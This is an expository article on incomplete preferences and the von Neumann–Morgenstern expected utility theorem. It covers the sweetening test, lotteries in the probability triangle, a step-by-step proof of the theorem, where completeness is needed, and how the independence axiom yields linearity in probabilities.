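# Partial-Order Preferences and von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility: Completeness, Lotteries and the Linearity Requirement

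## Preferences, orders and lotteries: the basic notions

Decision theory describes agents by their preferences, meaning which of two options they would rather have. Its standard model of a rational agent comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences meet a short list of conditions, the agent acts as though it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and ranked its options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. The numbers are the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. One of the conditions, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options, and economists and philosophers have long doubted it. People comparing two very different careers, for example, often find neither better but would not call them equally good. Much of the literature calls preferences with such gaps a partial order, though this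 is somewhat loose.

A partial order can fall short of a vNM utility function in two ways. It can leave some pairs of options unranked, and it may rank only final outcomes, not lotteries over them. Ranking the missing pairs of outcomes does not determine attitudes to risk.

### Outcomes and rankings

An outcome is a final result with no uncertainty left. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, asks for a description of the world "that captures everything that the agent cares about", which is a demanding standard. "A career in law" is too vague to be an outcome, because such a career may go well or badly. An outcome would be one particular career in law, with the pay, colleagues and retirement date all settled.

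Preference theory usually starts with weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent regards x as at least as good as y. Any pair of options then falls into one of four cases. If only x ≽ y holds, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If only y ≽ x holds, the agent strictly prefers y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable for that agent. Completeness rules out incomparability.

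Whether the last case ever occurs depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, which makes preferences complete, since an agent who must pick will pick something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On that view, it is easy to imagine pairs of options that an agent does not rank. The same entry contrasts investment portfolios, which an agent can plausibly rank throughout, with the harder comparison between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes several sources of such gaps. The agent may have a ranking but not yet have worked it out, the agent may be able to settle the matter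 in more than one way, or nothing may settle it, as perhaps with the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

Mathematicians classify rankings by whether they allow ties and whether they allow gaps (pairs that cannot be compared). All four types below are reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z).

| Type of ranking | Ties between distinct items | Unranked pairs |
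|---|---|---|
| Preorder | allowed | allowed |
| Partial order | forbidden | allowed |
| Total preorder | allowed | forbidden |
| Total (linear) order | forbidden | forbidden |

The common phrase "partial-order preferences" is slightly wrong by the definitions in this table. A shopper who does not care which of two identical cartons of milk they get has a tie between distinct items, which a partial order, properly defined, does not allow. Preferences are normally preorders, though grouping tied items together and ranking the groups gives a true partial order. Similarly, a utility function may give two outcomes the same number, so the ranking it induces is a total preorder and need not be a total order. Teaching material often skips this distinction, as when Bruda (2023) speaks of a "total order on prizes". The loose wording is harmless if readers don't conclude that ties are impossible, but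 confusing ties with gaps in the ranking is a serious mistake.

### The sweetening test

A tie (indifference) and a gap (incomparability) look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it.

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (C) and finds neither better. Now let A+ be the same legal career with slightly more pay. The person prefers A+ to A but still finds neither A+ nor C better.

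Had the person been indifferent between A and C, the raise would have made them strictly prefer A+ to C. Suppose A ∼ C and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ C, so A+ ≽ C by transitivity. If C ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ C ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, contradicting A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ C. Therefore, if a sweetening of A is not strictly preferred to C, the person was not indifferent between A and C.

The same pattern shows that no single utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose some function u gave one option a higher number than another exactly when the person preferred it.

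1. The person prefers neither A nor C to the other, so u(A) = u(C).
2. The person prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A) = u(C).
3. Therefore the person prefers A+ to C, which is false.

The argument uses only facts about strict preference, so calling the relation between A and C "indifference" does not avoid the contradiction.

The idea is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument. Several philosophers resist its conclusion, at least as a claim about what is really better than what. Some think that one career is better or the two are equal, and that we just don't know which. Others think that "better" is vague, like "bald", so one of the three ordinary relations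 holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks that A and C stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", and she reserves "incomparable" for things with no positive relation at all.

These disputes matter less to the structure of preferences than one might expect. If two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, which is all that incomparability means in order theory. If the ranking is vague, the comparisons that definitely hold still form a preorder in which A and C are incomparable. The objection from ignorance is more serious, because a person who has a complete ranking but cannot identify it by introspection will report incomparability where there is none.

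Another worry is that the test depends on transitivity. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet the drinker clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A threshold of this kind can produce the same pattern as the careers example. Suppose that A, C and A+ lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a single scale, and that the agent notices only differences greater than 1. The agent then prefers A+ to A and has no preference between C and either of them, even though the underlying scale ranks all three. A second raise can distinguish this case from a real gap in the ranking. If the person prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, each by a noticeable margin, then A++ and A lie more than 2 apart, and C cannot be within 1 of both. So if C stays unranked through two such raises, the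 threshold alone cannot explain it. With careers that seems quite likely, since a person can notice a raise without finding it relevant to the choice between careers.

The test also works in only one direction. If the sweetened option is preferred, the original two may have been tied, or they may have been unranked and the sweetening big enough to settle the choice, as tripling the lawyer's pay might. Gustafsson stipulates that two options are tied if the gap between them is so narrow that any change at all would close it. He also argues that a real gap should survive small changes to either option. So if a slightly worse legal career is still unranked against music, some slightly worse musical career should still be unranked against law.

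Trading behaviour is another, less reliable clue to whether someone is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. The LessWrong essay *Why Subagents* describes an eater who will not swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent eater would make either swap if it cost nothing. But the example assumes that people keep what they have when options are incomparable, and incomparability alone does not require this.

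### Lotteries and mixtures

Agents usually choose actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Decision theory models such an action as a lottery, an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) uses the common definition, in which only finitely many outcomes have a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome also counts as a lottery that assigns it probability 1.

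Two lotteries p and q can be combined into a third. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q runs p with probability α and q otherwise. The probability of each outcome in the mixture is the average of its probabilities in p and q, weighted by α and 1−α. The mixture is again a list of probabilities, with no information about how many draws produced them, so an agent's ranking of lotteries in this sense cannot depend on the number of draws.

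Most of what follows needs only three outcomes: worst (W), middle (M) and best (B). The agent prefers B to M and M to W. Let p be a fair coin toss between B and W, and let q be M for certain. The mixture 0.4p + 0.6q gives B with probability 0.2, W with probability 0.2 and M with probability 0.6.

Each lottery over W, M and B can be drawn as a point in what economists call the Marschak–Machina triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of W and the vertical axis shows the probability of B; the probability of M is whatever remains. Certainty of M is at the origin, certainty of W at the right-hand corner and certainty of B at the top. The sloping side from W to B contains the lotteries that give M zero probability, and the coin toss p is its midpoint. The mixture αp + (1−α)q lies on the straight line between p and q, a fraction α of the way from q to p. The mixture just computed is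 therefore 40 per cent of the way from the origin to p.

In this picture the agent's ranking of outcomes is a ranking of the three corners. The triangle has infinitely many other points.

### Ordinal utility

Numbers that carry only the order of the options make up an ordinal utility function. When the set of outcomes is finite, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. One direction is obvious, because numbers themselves are completely and transitively ordered. For the other, give each outcome the count of outcomes that it is at least as good as, itself included. W gets 1, M gets 2 and B gets 3. (Infinite sets can misbehave. If an agent ranks points of the plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties, no assignment of real numbers reproduces the ranking.)

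Applied to the careers, the same count gives A and C one point each and A+ two points. These numbers match the person's one preference, for A+ over A, but they also place A+ above C, where the person has no preference. Incomplete preferences, at least over finitely many outcomes, always allow a one-way representation like this, in which preferred outcomes get higher numbers but a higher number does not always indicate a preference. *Why Subagents* calls it a "weak" utility function. C could equally have been given 0 or 50, because the preferences do not constrain its number. Representing the missing preferences faithfully takes more than one function.

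Even for a complete ranking, ordinal utilities are arbitrary apart from their order. *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, describes a drinker who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists concluded that utility is nothing more than an order. They thought economics could do without the old idea of measurable quantities of pleasure, since choices among sure outcomes never reveal such quantities.

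This becomes a problem under risk, as in a choice between M for certain and the coin toss between B and W. If W, M and B have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the toss has an expected value of 1, the same as M. If the utility of B is 10 instead, the toss is worth 5 and M is still worth 1. If the utility of M is then raised to 9, M is worth more than the toss, which is still worth 5. All three assignments rank B above M and M above W, so they are equivalent as ordinal utilities. Yet an agent who followed the expected values would be indifferent in the first case, choose the toss in the second and choose M in the third.

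So the expected value of an ordinal utility has no meaning. A ranking of W, M and B does not show how far up M lies between W and B, but an agent's preferences between M and various lotteries over W and B can. Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern built their utilities on the same idea.

### Partial or total, outcomes or lotteries

Two questions are therefore open about any agent's preferences: whether they leave some pairs unranked, and whether they cover only outcomes or lotteries as well. The usual vocabulary makes it easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both. For instance, the textbook section *Preferences and Utility* states completeness as an axiom about "all pairs of outcomes", but the convention just before it counts lotteries as outcomes, so the axiom covers every point of the triangle, including its corners.

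An agent can satisfy the modest version but fail the strong one. Suppose someone ranks B over M and M over W, and compares a sure M with gambles between B and W. The person prefers M if the chance of B is 30 per cent or less, prefers the gamble if it is 80 per cent or more, and has no view in between. The sweetening test confirms that these are gaps and not ties, because the person prefers a 60 per cent chance of B to a 50 per cent chance but ranks neither against M. This is the same pattern as in the careers case, now among lotteries over three outcomes that the agent fully ranks.

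Robert Aumann had this kind of case in mind when he questioned completeness in 1962. In the passage Lederman quotes, Aumann asks whether rationality requires definite preferences between all possible lotteries, "even on a limited set of basic alternatives".

An agent who ranks every pair of lotteries also ranks every pair of outcomes, because each outcome is itself a lottery that yields that outcome with certainty. The person choosing between law and music therefore lacks a complete ranking of lotteries, whatever their attitude to risk. If that person eventually decides that music is better than either legal career, they rank C over A+ over A, and an ordinal utility function for the three outcomes exists. But that function does not determine how large a risk of ending up with A is worth taking, instead of a certain A+, for a chance of C.

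## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem identifies the conditions under which a single set of numbers on outcomes reproduces every preference an agent has between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern announced it in 1944 and published the proof in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition of their book. Daniel Bernoulli had already ranked gambles by expected utility in the eighteenth century, and HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the two versions as formally identical. But Bernoulli took utilities as given and used them to work out which gamble to accept, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the utilities from preferences.

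### The axioms and the theorem

In the four axioms, p, q and r stand for any lotteries, including sure outcomes.

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q. (Both mixtures give p and r probabilities above zero.)
- Independence: for any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

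Some presentations have a fifth axiom. In *Preference*, it is "reduction", which requires an agent to be indifferent between a two-stage lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. This axiom holds automatically for lotteries as defined earlier.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it is not worth taking for a modest gain. This is a substantive restriction on preferences, though many authors treat it as a technical convenience. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, give the common example of someone who would like an extra dollar but would not accept any risk of being tortured to death to get it. This attitude violates continuity, yet many people find it permissible. Independence also has critics, and explaining their objections requires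 the geometry in the next section.

The theorem can now be stated for a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of x under the lottery p, and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v(x) = a·u(x) + c for some positive number a and some number c.

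### The proof

If such a function u exists, the preferences it represents satisfy the axioms. Expected utilities are real numbers, so they rank all lotteries completely and transitively. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. Mixing p and q with the same r therefore multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α without changing its sign, which gives independence. Continuity holds because, if p has a higher expected utility than q and q has a higher one than r, then p mixed with a small enough chance of r still ranks above q, and r mixed with a small enough chance of p still ranks below it.

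The other direction has to construct u from the preferences, and takes five steps.

1. Fix the two ends of the scale. By completeness and transitivity, a finite set of outcomes has a best member B and a worst member W. If B ∼ W, all outcomes are tied, independence and transitivity make all lotteries tied as well, and any constant function will do. Otherwise B ≻ W. Set u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0, and write G(α) for the gamble that gives B with probability α and W otherwise.

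2. Show that a higher chance of B is always better. Compare G(0.7) with G(0.4). Both give B with probability at least 0.4 and W with probability at least 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, which goes to B in the first gamble and to W in the second. Since B ≻ W, independence gives G(0.7) ≻ G(0.4). The same argument works for any two chances.

3. Match every outcome to a gamble. Outcomes tied with B or W already have their numbers, so take an x strictly between them. G(1) is B, which is better than x, and G(0) is W, which is worse. By step 2 and transitivity, if some gamble is better than x, so is every gamble with a higher chance of B. Let t be the point where these better gambles begin. By completeness, G(t) is better than x, worse than x or tied with it.
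   - Suppose G(t) ≻ x. By continuity, one can mix a little W into G(t) and still have something better than x. But the result is a gamble with a chance of B below t, where no gamble is better than x.
   - Suppose x ≻ G(t). By continuity, one can mix a little B into G(t) and still have something worse than x. But the result has a chance of B above t, where every gamble is better than x.
   - So x ∼ G(t). By step 2 and transitivity, no other chance gives a tie. Set u(x) = t.

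4. Substitute. Take any lottery p and replace each outcome x in it with the matching gamble G(u(x)). By independence, each replacement produces a lottery that is exactly as good as the one before, and transitivity links the first lottery to the last. The last contains only B and W, and its chance of B is Σ p(x)u(x).

5. Compare. Every lottery is now tied with a gamble between B and W whose chance of B equals the lottery's expected utility. By step 2 the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance, and by transitivity it prefers the corresponding lottery.

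Uniqueness follows from step 3. Suppose v also represents the preferences. Since x is tied with G(u(x)), their scores under v must be equal, so v(x) = u(x)v(B) + (1 − u(x))v(W), which rearranges to v(x) = [v(B) − v(W)]·u(x) + v(W). The bracket is positive because B ≻ W, so v differs from u only in its unit and its zero. Conversely, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every expected utility, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

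Suppose an agent is indifferent between M for certain and a 45 per cent chance of B (with W otherwise), so that u(W) = 0, u(M) = 0.45 and u(B) = 1. The agent must choose between a lottery that gives W with probability 0.2, M with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and a fair coin toss between W and B. The ranking of outcomes alone does not settle the choice, because the first lottery has a smaller chance of both the worst outcome and the best. Step 4 replaces the 0.5 on M with 0.225 on B and 0.275 on W. The first lottery is therefore as good as a gamble with a 0.525 chance of B, while the coin toss has a 0.5 chance, so the agent prefers the first. If u(M) were below 0.4, the agent would prefer the coin toss.

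### Where the proof stops without completeness

Steps 1 and 3 use completeness directly. Step 1 is easy to repair without it. The person choosing between law and music has no best outcome among A, A+ and C, because neither A+ nor C is at least as good as the other. But the proof needs only one outcome above all three and one below them, so we could add an ideal career and a terrible one.

Step 3 cannot be repaired in this way. The person described earlier prefers the gamble to a sure M when the chance of B is at least 80 per cent, prefers M when it is at most 30 per cent, and does not rank the two in between. No chance of B produces a tie, so there is no number to serve as u(M). In the comparison above, setting u(M) at 0.3 would give the first lottery a utility of 0.45 and favour the coin toss, while setting it at 0.8 would give the first lottery 0.7 and favour it instead.

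Continuity does not rule out this gap in the person's preferences. As described, the person violates continuity as well as completeness, because they prefer M to the gamble at exactly 30 per cent but not at any higher chance. But this violation depends only on how the endpoints are treated. If the person also has no view at exactly 30 and exactly 80 per cent, their preferences can satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, and violate only completeness.

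A list of axioms can also imply completeness without stating it, so some versions of the theorem do not list it. Bossert and Suzumura (2014), in *Expected utility without full transitivity*, use an axiom called solvability, which says that every lottery is tied with some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. This assumes the result of step 3 for all lotteries. Any two such gambles can be compared by their chances of B, so transitivity then makes any two lotteries comparable. Anyone who doubts completeness therefore has reason to doubt solvability too.

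The proof also depends on distinguishing indifference from incomparability. If an agent has no strict preference between any two lotteries, completeness makes the agent indifferent among all of them, and a constant utility function represents that. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, studies decision-makers whose rankings depend on what they have been able to confirm so far, and for whom "not yet able to compare" is distinct from "indifferent". Prasad constructs such preferences that satisfy adapted versions of the usual axioms but have no expected utility representation. The representation fails because of stages of knowledge at which no two lotteries are comparable. The theorem holds again under the added assumption that, around every stage, the decision-maker either ranks some pair or is indifferent among all lotteries.

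### What the numbers mean

A vNM utility of 0.45 for M means indifference between M and a lottery that gives B with a 45 per cent chance and W otherwise. Since the zero and the unit are conventional, the number has no meaning by itself. If u(W) = 10 and u(B) = 110 instead, u(M) becomes 55. The first lottery in the example then scores 62.5 and the coin toss 60, so the first lottery is still preferred. M has five and a half times the utility of W on the new scale, but that ratio comes only from the choice of zero.

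Ratios of differences do carry information. On the first scale, the step from M to B is 0.55 and the step from W to M is 0.45; on the second, they are 55 and 45. The ratio is 11 to 9 on both scales because the odds at which the agent is indifferent determine it. *Preference* compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both zero and unit, so it is meaningless to call one day twice as hot as another, but whether one rise in temperature was twice as large as another does not depend on the scale.

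A change of scale that keeps only the order of the outcomes does not preserve these ratios. For instance, squaring the original utilities lowers the first lottery's score to about 0.401, which puts it below the coin toss.

The same method can measure outcomes outside the original range. Suppose the agent prefers some further outcome D to B. If B for certain is tied with an even chance of D or W, then half of u(D) must equal 1, so u(D) is 2.

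These utilities don't measure how much the agent enjoys anything. Two people may both be indifferent between M and the 45 per cent gamble, one because they find M dull and the other because they dislike taking risks, and the theorem assigns M the same utility for both. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls vNM utility a "decision utility" for this reason, and contrasts it with welfare. Different people's utilities also can't simply be added or compared, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

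A deeper disagreement is about whether utilities describe anything beyond preferences. According to Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the orthodox view treats utilities as mathematical constructs out of preferences. Having certain utilities is then just having preferences with a certain structure, so an agent does not prefer a lottery because it has higher expected utility. On this view, an agent with a gap in its preferences has no vNM utility function, not even one hidden from introspection. Easwaran prefers to start with utilities and probabilities and derive from them what an agent ought to prefer. His ordering is still incomplete because it leaves some pairs unranked, and he allows that a life in the army and a life in the priesthood may be too different for an overall comparison.

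On the orthodox view, the theorem proves that agents who satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility, but it does not establish whether anyone should satisfy them. *Preference* lists the rationality of the axioms as a separate premise in the argument for maximising expected utility. So a reason to doubt that rational preferences must be complete is equally a reason to doubt that a rational agent must have a vNM utility function.

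### Early doubts about completeness

As McCarthy and colleagues report, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found completeness "very dubious" and claimed that a theory without it was still possible, with a vector of numbers in place of a single utility. They did not give the details. Other writers questioned the axiom over the following decade, including Robert Thrall in 1954 and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957.

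The best-known criticism of the completeness axiom came from Aumann (1962), whose *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* develops a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without it. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought completeness and other axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness, unlike the others, hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents. The contrast has some intuitive force. Someone who notices that they prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has a reason to reconsider, but it's much less clear that being unable to rank two careers is a mistake.

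Aumann gave two kinds of example. Some decisions are highly hypothetical, and a person who will never face them may feel unable to reach an honest answer. Others are too complex for intuition, and the person may prefer to leave them undecided. The proof relies on hypothetical cases, so it is not enough that a person could form the preference if the occasion arose. To give the clarinettist's career a number in step 3, the person must say what chance of the best life on the list, with the worst life otherwise, would be exactly as good as that career. Hardly anyone faces this choice, and it seems at least as difficult as the original one between law and music.

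Complexity is a problem in ordinary decisions too. A patient might have to choose between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and one that offers 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality favours the first, 14 to 13.5. But a patient with no clear preference between the treatments may be equally unsure whether multiplication is the right way to combine length and quality.

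### The argument from forced choice

The main defence of completeness is that an agent has to choose something. Someone offered a legal career and a musical one will take one or neither, and taking neither is also a choice. On this view, a theory of choice does not need to allow for incomplete preferences.

Even for economists who identify preferences with choices, completeness still requires an agent to choose the same way in the same circumstances. A person who chooses law on one occasion and music on another, with nothing else changed, has no settled choice between them. But no single choice between two options can count against completeness, since whatever the person chooses is by definition what they prefer.

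The usual reply is that people can choose without having a preference, by tossing a coin, following habit or taking the option nearest to hand. *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) distinguishes not caring about the difference between two options from not knowing enough to decide between them. Both can lead a person to pick at random, but the essay argues that treating them as the same state makes preferences intransitive.

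In the careers case, an observer who treats random picking as indifference will record A ∼ C and C ∼ A+, although the person reliably takes A+ over A. The recorded preferences are then complete but not transitive, and the theorem requires both properties.

Defenders of completeness can answer that the person need not pick at random. The person might adopt a policy of always taking music over either legal career, and their choices among the three would then be complete and transitive. That is correct, and if the policy covered all lotteries and satisfied continuity and independence, the theorem would supply a utility function for those choices. But having to choose does not by itself give anyone a reason to adopt such a policy. That would require a further argument, such as the money-pump argument that an agent without such a policy will lose out over a series of trades.

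Another response is to keep both notions and give each its own ranking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one relation for preferences that decision-makers can persuade others are correct, and a second for preferences that others cannot persuade them are mistaken. The first may be incomplete, but the second is complete because the decision-maker eventually has to act. This seems the right way to accommodate the fact behind the argument from forced choice, which is that people need to reach decisions and can reasonably want deliberation to end in one. It does not follow that they preferred the chosen option before they started deliberating, or that acting makes them prefer it.

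The difference matters because, under a vNM utility function, each comparison constrains many others. Suppose the person with no view between 30 and 80 per cent has to choose between M and a 60 per cent chance of B, and takes M on a whim. If we read that choice as a preference, u(M) is at least 0.6. The lottery with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on W, M and B then has an expected utility of at least 0.6, so it ranks above the fair coin toss, even though the person had no view about that comparison either and was never asked to make it.

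## The independence axiom and linearity in probabilities

In the last example, reading one whim as a preference settled how the person ranked two lotteries that nobody had asked about. Single comparisons reach this far because of the independence axiom. The axiom, as stated earlier, requires for every r and every α above 0 that

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

With probability α, the first mixture leads to p and the second to q. Otherwise, both lead to r. An agent who satisfies the independence axiom ranks the mixtures by comparing only p and q, whatever r is and however likely it is.

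Suppose someone prefers a sure M to a fair coin toss between B and W. The independence axiom then requires them to prefer a 10 per cent chance of M to a 10 per cent chance of the toss, whether the other 90 per cent holds W or B. They cannot choose M when the other branch is good and the toss when it is bad. In general, the value of one branch of a lottery cannot depend on what the other branches hold.

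### From independence to a linear function

A function U on lotteries is linear if U(αp + (1−α)r) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(r). Expected utility is linear. The earlier proof that preferences following expected utility satisfy independence used only this linearity, so preferences that follow any linear function also satisfy independence.

The converse also requires completeness, transitivity and continuity. Given these axioms, independence guarantees a linear function because it justifies every substitution in step 4 of the proof. The probabilities therefore appear in the final formula only as multipliers.

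Without continuity this can fail. For example, an agent might always prefer the lottery with the lower chance of W and break ties by choosing the higher chance of B. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. But the agent prefers M to every gamble between B and W with any chance of W, so u(M) would have to be at least as high as u(B), even though the agent prefers B to M.

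Even when a linear function fits an agent's preferences, nonlinear functions can fit them too. Cubing every expected utility leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged, but the cubed scores are not linear in the probabilities. So independence guarantees only that some linear function fits the preferences. A complete ranking of lotteries may also fit no linear function, for example when an agent scores each lottery by the lowest expected utility that any of several utility functions gives it.

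Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, assume only independence and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. They show that the preferences then correspond to a collection of groups of utility functions, with p ≽ q exactly when every group contains at least one function that gives p an expected utility at least as high as q's. If the preferences are also complete, the groups can be chosen so that any two share a function. If they are instead transitive and continuous, one function per group is enough, and if they meet all three conditions, a single function is enough overall. Expected utilities appear in every version, so the linearity comes from independence, and the other axioms reduce the number of functions needed.

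### Straight and parallel indifference curves

In the lottery triangle, an indifference curve joins lotteries that are tied with one another. Let u(W) = 0, u(M) = m and u(B) = 1, and let w and b be a lottery's chances of W and B. Its expected utility is b + m(1 − w − b). Setting this equal to a constant k and solving for b gives

b = (k − m)/(1 − m) + [m/(1 − m)]·w.

This is a straight line with slope m/(1 − m). Changing k moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so all the indifference curves are parallel. If u(M) is 0.45, as in the earlier example, the slope is 9/11. Machina (1990) points out in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that the slope of one curve is enough to recover an expected utility maximiser's preferences over the whole triangle.

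The axiom gives the same picture without any formula. If p ∼ q, mixing both with q shows that every lottery on the line between them is tied with q, so the curve is straight. Mixing both with another lottery r shortens the line and moves it towards r without turning it, and its ends are still tied, so the curves are parallel.

A more general result covers strict preferences and gaps as well as ties. The difference p − q lists the changes in probability that turn q into p. If q is the fair toss between B and W and p is a sure M, the changes are +1 for M and −0.5 each for B and W. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the direction of p − q, not on its length or on where the two lotteries lie in the triangle.

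To see why, suppose s ≽ t and p − q = λ(s − t) for some λ > 0. Let β = 1/(1 + λ).

1. Rearranging the equation shows that βp + (1−β)t and βq + (1−β)s are the same lottery.
2. Since s ≽ t, independence gives βp + (1−β)s ≽ βp + (1−β)t.
3. By step 1, the right-hand side is βq + (1−β)s. So βp + (1−β)s ≽ βq + (1−β)s.
4. Both sides now contain s with the same probability. Independence, read from the mixtures back to their parts, gives p ≽ q.

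No step of the argument uses completeness, so the result applies to agents with gaps in their preferences. The person from the earlier sections has no view between a sure M and the fair toss. Suppose one lottery gives chances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 of W, M and B, and another gives chances 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, which is 0.4 times the difference between M and the toss. If the person's preferences satisfy independence, the person has no view about this pair either.

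Their gap therefore has the same shape everywhere in the triangle. Chances of B between 30 and 80 per cent correspond to slopes between 3/7 and 4 from M. Moving up and to the right from any lottery at a slope in that range leads to a lottery that the person does not rank against the first. For an agent with a single utility function, the range narrows to one slope, and the agent is indifferent between lotteries on any line with that slope.

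### What linearity leaves open

Linearity in probabilities is easily confused with linearity in money. The expected monetary value of a gamble is linear in both, but expected utility need only be linear in probabilities. Machina illustrates the difference with the St Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if heads comes up on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. For someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the game is worth about $9. Each extra dollar adds less to this person's utility, but halving the probability of a prize still halves the weight that prize's utility gets in the expected utility.

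Linearity also doesn't require an agent to be neutral about risk. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money they win, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain. The agent would accept $25 in place of a gamble with an expected value of $50, and still satisfy independence. In the triangle, more risk-averse agents have steeper indifference curves. Independence requires the slope to be the same everywhere but doesn't limit how steep it is. An agent can even want both insurance and lottery tickets without violating independence. Milton Friedman and Savage showed in 1948 that a utility curve that bends one way at low wealth and the other way at high wealth can explain both.

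Finally, linearity in probabilities does not require the values of goods received together to add up. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) illustrate complementarity with a left shoe, which is worth more to someone who also has the right one. The pair is a separate outcome with its own utility, which might be 10 even if each shoe alone has a utility of 0. A fair toss between the left shoe and the right shoe then has an expected utility of 0, because it always yields a single shoe.

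HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the independence axiom with a traveller who prefers one travel agency's ticket to Paris to another's ticket to London. Both agencies then introduce the same chance of giving customers London theatre vouchers instead of the plane ticket. The vouchers would go well with a ticket to London, but no customer gets both, so the traveller has no reason to change agency.

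### The argument from exclusive branches

The standard argument for independence generalises the traveller's reasoning. Only one branch of a lottery happens, so the outcome in one branch cannot affect the value of the outcome in another, whereas a right shoe adds to the value of a left one because the two are used together.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this idea but never stated the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utilities" for classes of tied lotteries, and assumed that these classes could be mixed just as lotteries can. This makes sense only if replacing a lottery with one tied to it leaves the value of any mixture unchanged, which is a version of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure to adding masses, where the total stays the same if one object is replaced by another of equal mass. Experience has confirmed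 this rule for masses, but experiments on choice have often contradicted its counterpart for lotteries. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained how it was hidden in the original theory.

The economist Paul Samuelson was slow to accept the independence axiom. Savage first persuaded him with an argument about betting, but Samuelson found it more convincing that a lottery's branches are mutually exclusive. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he credited his conversion to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", a passage that Fishburn and Wakker quote.

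Machina explains the argument with a coin toss. The coin lands tails with probability 1−α, and the agent then gets r. Before the toss, the agent must say whether they want p or q if it lands heads. Their answer matters only if the coin lands heads, in which case they face a plain choice between p and q, so they should answer as they would without the coin.

One objection is that people may care about what they missed. Because only one branch happens, the branches cannot be enjoyed together, but an outcome can still be more disappointing or less fair because of what else might have happened. The argument assumes that someone who gets heads should regard p and q exactly as if there had never been a tails branch.

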